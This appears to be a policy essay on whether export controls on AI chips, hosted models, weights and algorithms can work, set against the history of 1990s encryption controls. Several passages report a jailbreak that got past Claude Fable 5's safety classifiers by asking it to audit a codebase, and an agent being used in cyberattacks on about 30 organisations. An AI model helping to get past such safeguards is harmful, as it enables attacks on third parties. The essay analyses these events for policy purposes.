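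Controls on encryption still had an effect after 1996, so Cody's history is too simple. Cody says the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department by then because it had become clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. The department went on limiting key length for three more years, and the limits kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products. The encryption case is therefore better evidence that controls on software lose their effect over time than that they never work. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar argument about AI. They write that even if a restriction fails in the end, "it fails slowly", and a country that goes months or years without the best models suffers real harm in the meantime.

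AI also has points of control that encryption lacked. PGP ran on a home computer, and anyone with a copy needed nothing else to use it. Most people use the strongest AI models over the internet and never receive the weights. Training such a model can take a cluster of 100,000 chips that costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all 50 top-ranked models. In 1999, by contrast, researchers found foreign encryption products in 35 countries.

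AI also poses a different kind of harm from encryption because it can carry out much of an attack itself. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the evidence comes from a company reporting on its own product. Still, one group with one capable model might do this kind of damage.

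### Five things a government could control

Whether AI is more like PGP or a fighter aircraft depends on which part of it a government tries to control. Some developers keep their weights closed and sell access to a hosted model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model.

| What to control | How easily people can copy it | Suppliers | What the US government has tried |
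|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very hard to copy without advanced factories | A few manufacturers | Licences since 2022, extended in November 2026 to chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| Access to hosted models | Users get answers but not the weights | A few companies for the best models | A June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, which it lifted after 18 days |
| Closed weights | Easy for anyone who obtains the file | The same few companies | A January 2025 rule that it never enforced |
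| Published weights | Easy to copy, but the largest models are expensive to run | Several developers, with Chinese companies in the lead | No export limit; officials considered restricting Chinese models |
| Algorithms | Easy once someone publishes them | Any capable research group | A December 2026 request to pause one kind of research |

The June 2026 order is the closest parallel to the encryption controls, because the government enforced it and then gave it up.

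### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to find and fix security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. The company left a margin for error by setting them to block many harmless requests as well.

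Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

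At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

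The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through cloud companies also lost access, and some businesses had to stop work mid-task.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this letter the government's first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model.

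The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

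Another possible motive, according to a single-source report mentioned by Tech Policy Press, was officials' worry that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might reproduce its abilities.

The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer security, which could happen within a few weeks. Officials had also seen the encryption controls as a way to gain time, though they had hoped to gain years.

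On 26 June a second letter allowed approved American institutions and some other partners to use Mythos again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

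By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the classifier would also make Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for joint research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

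### Why the order ended

Of the four explanations for the end of the encryption controls, unenforceability fits the Anthropic case worst, at least in the simple sense. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and customers could not keep a copy of a model that ran only on the provider's computers, so the control worked more completely than the encryption controls ever did.

But cutting off access to Fable did not necessarily prevent the harm. Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one demonstration attack in the report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it tested only one technique. If Anthropic was right, the order prevented almost none of the specific harm that prompted it.

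The result is weaker evidence about the model's full abilities. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Britain's AI Security Institute gave models ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed it three times and GPT-5.5 twice, although Cody reports one success for GPT-5.5. These numbers are too small to show whether Anthropic's model had a real lead.

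Cody thinks the reversal showed that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered similar abilities. That competition may have influenced officials, but GPT-5.5 was already available when they issued the order, so its existence alone cannot explain why they changed their minds 18 days later.

Commercial pressure better explains the speed. Anthropic objected that the government had forced it to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might disappear overnight. CEPA, a policy institute, wrote that customers in Europe and Asia were looking for less erratic suppliers.

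Foreign competitors used the order in their advertising, much as Brokat had used the limits on American browsers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese company Z.ai released a model the next day that customers could run on their own hardware, and marketed it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory promoted its model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence, but nobody trains such a model in a day, so the order can have affected only when Z.ai released its model and how it sold it.

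Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. That is plausible, but no internal papers or interviews have yet shown how much this concern mattered to the officials who lifted the order.

The courts had little time to affect the outcome. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, a week before the order ended. The government had reasons to avoid a ruling. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, but barred all foreigners. The government would also probably have had to argue that answering a foreigner's question over the internet exports the model, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as a considerable stretch. The user never sees the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department had treated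 cloud computing as a service outside its rules. This weakness concerned the meaning of "export", whereas Bernstein had argued that code is speech.

The official explanation was about harm. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Commerce Department researchers tested the new classifier, which addressed the technique that had caused the alarm. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

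A government that wanted to reverse an expensive mistake might have given the same explanation. If other models could already do what the jailbreak allowed, blocking it in Fable reduced the danger very little. Most likely, officials found the remaining harm tolerable, and the cost of the order gave them a strong reason to reach that conclusion quickly. Hostility between the administration and Anthropic may help explain why the order was so harsh. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

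A settlement was also easier to reach than it had been over key escrow, because Anthropic could change Fable's safeguards for every user by updating its own computers. The government could therefore ask for a safer product without waiting for buyers to accept it.

A more serious harm strengthens the case for controlling access to hosted models, because the government can stop access almost immediately and restore it on conditions. But the control prevents little harm, even at first, if a downloadable model has the same dangerous ability. If only one or two American companies have models with that ability, the control might be useful for months, until a foreign or open-weight developer catches up.

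A long-lasting control would also need a better way of deciding who may use the model. Nationality is hard to verify, and the group that attacked 30 organisations in 2025 used ordinary commercial accounts. Users can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. A provider can look for accounts that do this and block them, but the control then again depends on the provider knowing who its customers are.

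### Chips and rented computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Smugglers can move chips across a border, but they cannot copy them as people copied PGP. Advanced chips also come from a few manufacturers, which depend on a few suppliers of equipment.

The weakness of the chip controls was that companies could use chips without owning them, and Chinese companies did so by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. American authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

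The government had also confused buyers about its own rules. In May 2025 it announced it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. Quartz (2026) reported that questions then arose about whether Chinese companies had acquired advanced chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that an older rule still required licences for Chinese-owned firms abroad.

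A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the government counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving such customers. Operators that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

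The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials saw a higher risk of diversion there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips going to American-owned companies in those countries if the exporter reports them. It is too early to judge the effect, but the government responded to a leak by widening the control, whereas in 1999 it responded to growing foreign supply by dropping most of its limits.

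Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the earlier restrictions failed because, after three years, Chinese models were at or near the frontier and cost much less. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are better evidence of low prices and popularity than of equal ability. A narrowing gap also does not show that the controls had no effect, because it might have narrowed faster without them.

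Their argument about incentives is stronger. They suggest the restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper system of its own. When Washington approved limited sales of a better American chip, the H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, to create demand for Chinese chips. The encryption controls had given foreign suppliers a similar opening. Chips are far harder to make than encryption programs, so foreign alternatives should take longer to develop, but they still limit how long the control can last.

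Better algorithms shorten the delay too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that they halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a laboratory has only 1/k of the computing power that a rival used to train a model, the wait before it can match that model is roughly:

delay in months = 8 × log₂ k

A laboratory with a quarter of its rival's computing power would need 16 months to match the rival's model, and one with a tenth would need about 27 months. This assumes that the laboratory learns new methods as soon as its rival does and gets no more chips. By the time it catches up, the rival will probably have a better model.

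A delay of one to three years is valuable if the danger comes from training the newest models or running huge numbers of copies, because defenders could use the time to repair vulnerable software. A more serious harm therefore strengthens the case for chip controls, probably for several years, as long as the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking equipment cooperate.

The case is weaker if one group could cause a catastrophe with a model that already exists. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, its largest published model. That is a lot for a private individual but very few compared with a cluster of 100,000, and officials could not track every group of 64. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that new algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market will eventually defeat any single control. It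 recommends combining limits on computing power with controls on access to models.

### Closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The entry covered the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It was part of a larger rule that also sorted countries into three groups for chip exports. Eighteen close allies got the best terms, countries under arms embargoes faced an almost complete ban, and the rest had limits on how much computing power they could import.

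Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would abandon the rule, which it said had stifled American innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the rule only in November 2026, although some accounts treat the May announcement as its end. When the bureau removed it, it noted that nobody had ever enforced it.

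In June 2026, the export list still had an entry for closed model weights, but the government was not enforcing it. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the administration had declined to enforce its predecessor's control on models and then introduced its own.

The government never enforced the rule, so its end does not show whether officials can contain closed weights. Industry and American allies in the middle group had protested against it. Their opposition resembles the commercial and diplomatic pressure against encryption controls, but it came before any leak.

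The threshold would have gone out of date anyway. If better algorithms halve the computing power that a model needs every eight months, then by December 2026 a developer could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 with about a seventh as many, which would put the new model below the limit. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys had also become outdated as computers got faster.

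An export licence also adds little protection for a closed model, because a company that sells access already has good reason not to give away the weights. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needs to make the model safer. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that people born abroad make up as much as 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading laboratories, though some will be citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules do not restrict.

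Licensing would not prevent the theft of a model, because a thief would not apply for a licence. If a model were dangerous enough, the government would do better to regulate how the company guards the model file, for example by limiting how many employees can copy it and requiring secure computers. These measures would be expensive, but they would apply to a few companies and not to ordinary computer users.

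A graver harm makes a stronger case for guarding closed weights than for controlling any other AI software, because the weights are still in a few known places and a leak would be permanent. The protection lasts until someone steals the weights or another developer publishes an equally capable model. It could be years before a theft, but the time until an equal model is published depends on how far behind published models are.

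### Published weights and the gap with closed models

On 23 July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. It was the most capable open-weight model they had tested for hacking, and Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report the main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
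| Running the attacker's own code by exploiting flaws in V8, a part of web browsers | 0 of 41 tasks | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completing the whole network attack | 1 attempt in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The closed models were clearly ahead, especially at the difficult step of turning a flaw into a working attack. But Kimi K3 had completed a network attack that, a few weeks earlier, only closed models were known to have completed.

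The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Those safeguards are normally on for the public. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone with the weights can train such safeguards out. The gap between the closed models and Kimi K3 in what attackers can actually use may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

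A success rate of one in ten also offers less protection than it seems, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. In an earlier British test of other models on a similar simulated attack, a full attempt cost only about £65. A real company might notice the first few failures and block the attacker, so the calculation is too pessimistic for well-defended networks. Repetition also helps much less with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 had no complete successes.

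American export licensing cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights in China. The US government could restrict Americans' use of the model, and officials reportedly considered doing so in July. A group writing for 179 founders and companies opposed the idea, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a statement supporting open weights. They argued that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'.

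But American industry was divided. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that same week. Both companies sell access to closed models, which compete with the free ones. In the 1990s, large American software companies had little to gain from the encryption limits, so they could lobby together against them. A control that hurts some powerful companies and helps others may last longer, whether or not it works.

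A government can also control some use of published AI models through cloud companies, an option it did not have with PGP. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs so much hardware that most people will rent the hardware from a cloud company. The letter on behalf of the 179 founders and companies acknowledged that cloud companies could verify users, keep records and limit each user's use of a model. These checks could stop many careless or poorly funded attackers, but not a government or criminal group with its own chips.

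Once a capable model's weights are public, an export control can no longer keep the model from the people most determined to misuse it, so a more serious harm adds little to the case for one. The stronger case is for testing a model before its developer publishes it. That would require China's agreement as well as America's, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. China has its own reasons to consider limits, such as the risk that someone could use a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Any such agreement would work only until a developer outside it could train a comparable model. Checks by cloud companies would lose their value as smaller models, which need less hardware, became capable of the same attacks.

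### Algorithms and research

Algorithms are the hardest part of AI to contain. A method for training a model more cheaply can fit in a short paper or a researcher's memory. The encryption rules covered such knowledge too, but most researchers ignored them.

Some knowledge spreads more slowly, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that frontier laboratories have built up know-how that money alone cannot buy. But they expect experts to move to whichever countries offer the best pay and equipment, which makes controls on knowledge less effective over time. Strict limits on what foreign researchers may learn could speed up these moves by driving those researchers out of American laboratories.

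A graver harm could justify secrecy for one specific discovery, such as a method for building a weapon. It is a much weaker reason to control training methods in general, because they have many harmless uses and many people work on them. Even a well-kept secret may last only until another group finds the same method. That could take months or years, and outsiders have little way to predict how long.

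In December 2026 Axios reported that US officials had asked AI laboratories to pause work on using AI to break encryption. The harm could be severe, since banks, governments and internet users all depend on encryption, and a new attack could spread as easily as any other published mathematics. A request avoids the legal problem of requiring researchers to get permission before they publish. It is practical because only a few companies have the strongest models, but it works only if they cooperate. It also does not stop a foreign laboratory, or anyone with a capable enough open-weight model, from doing the same work.
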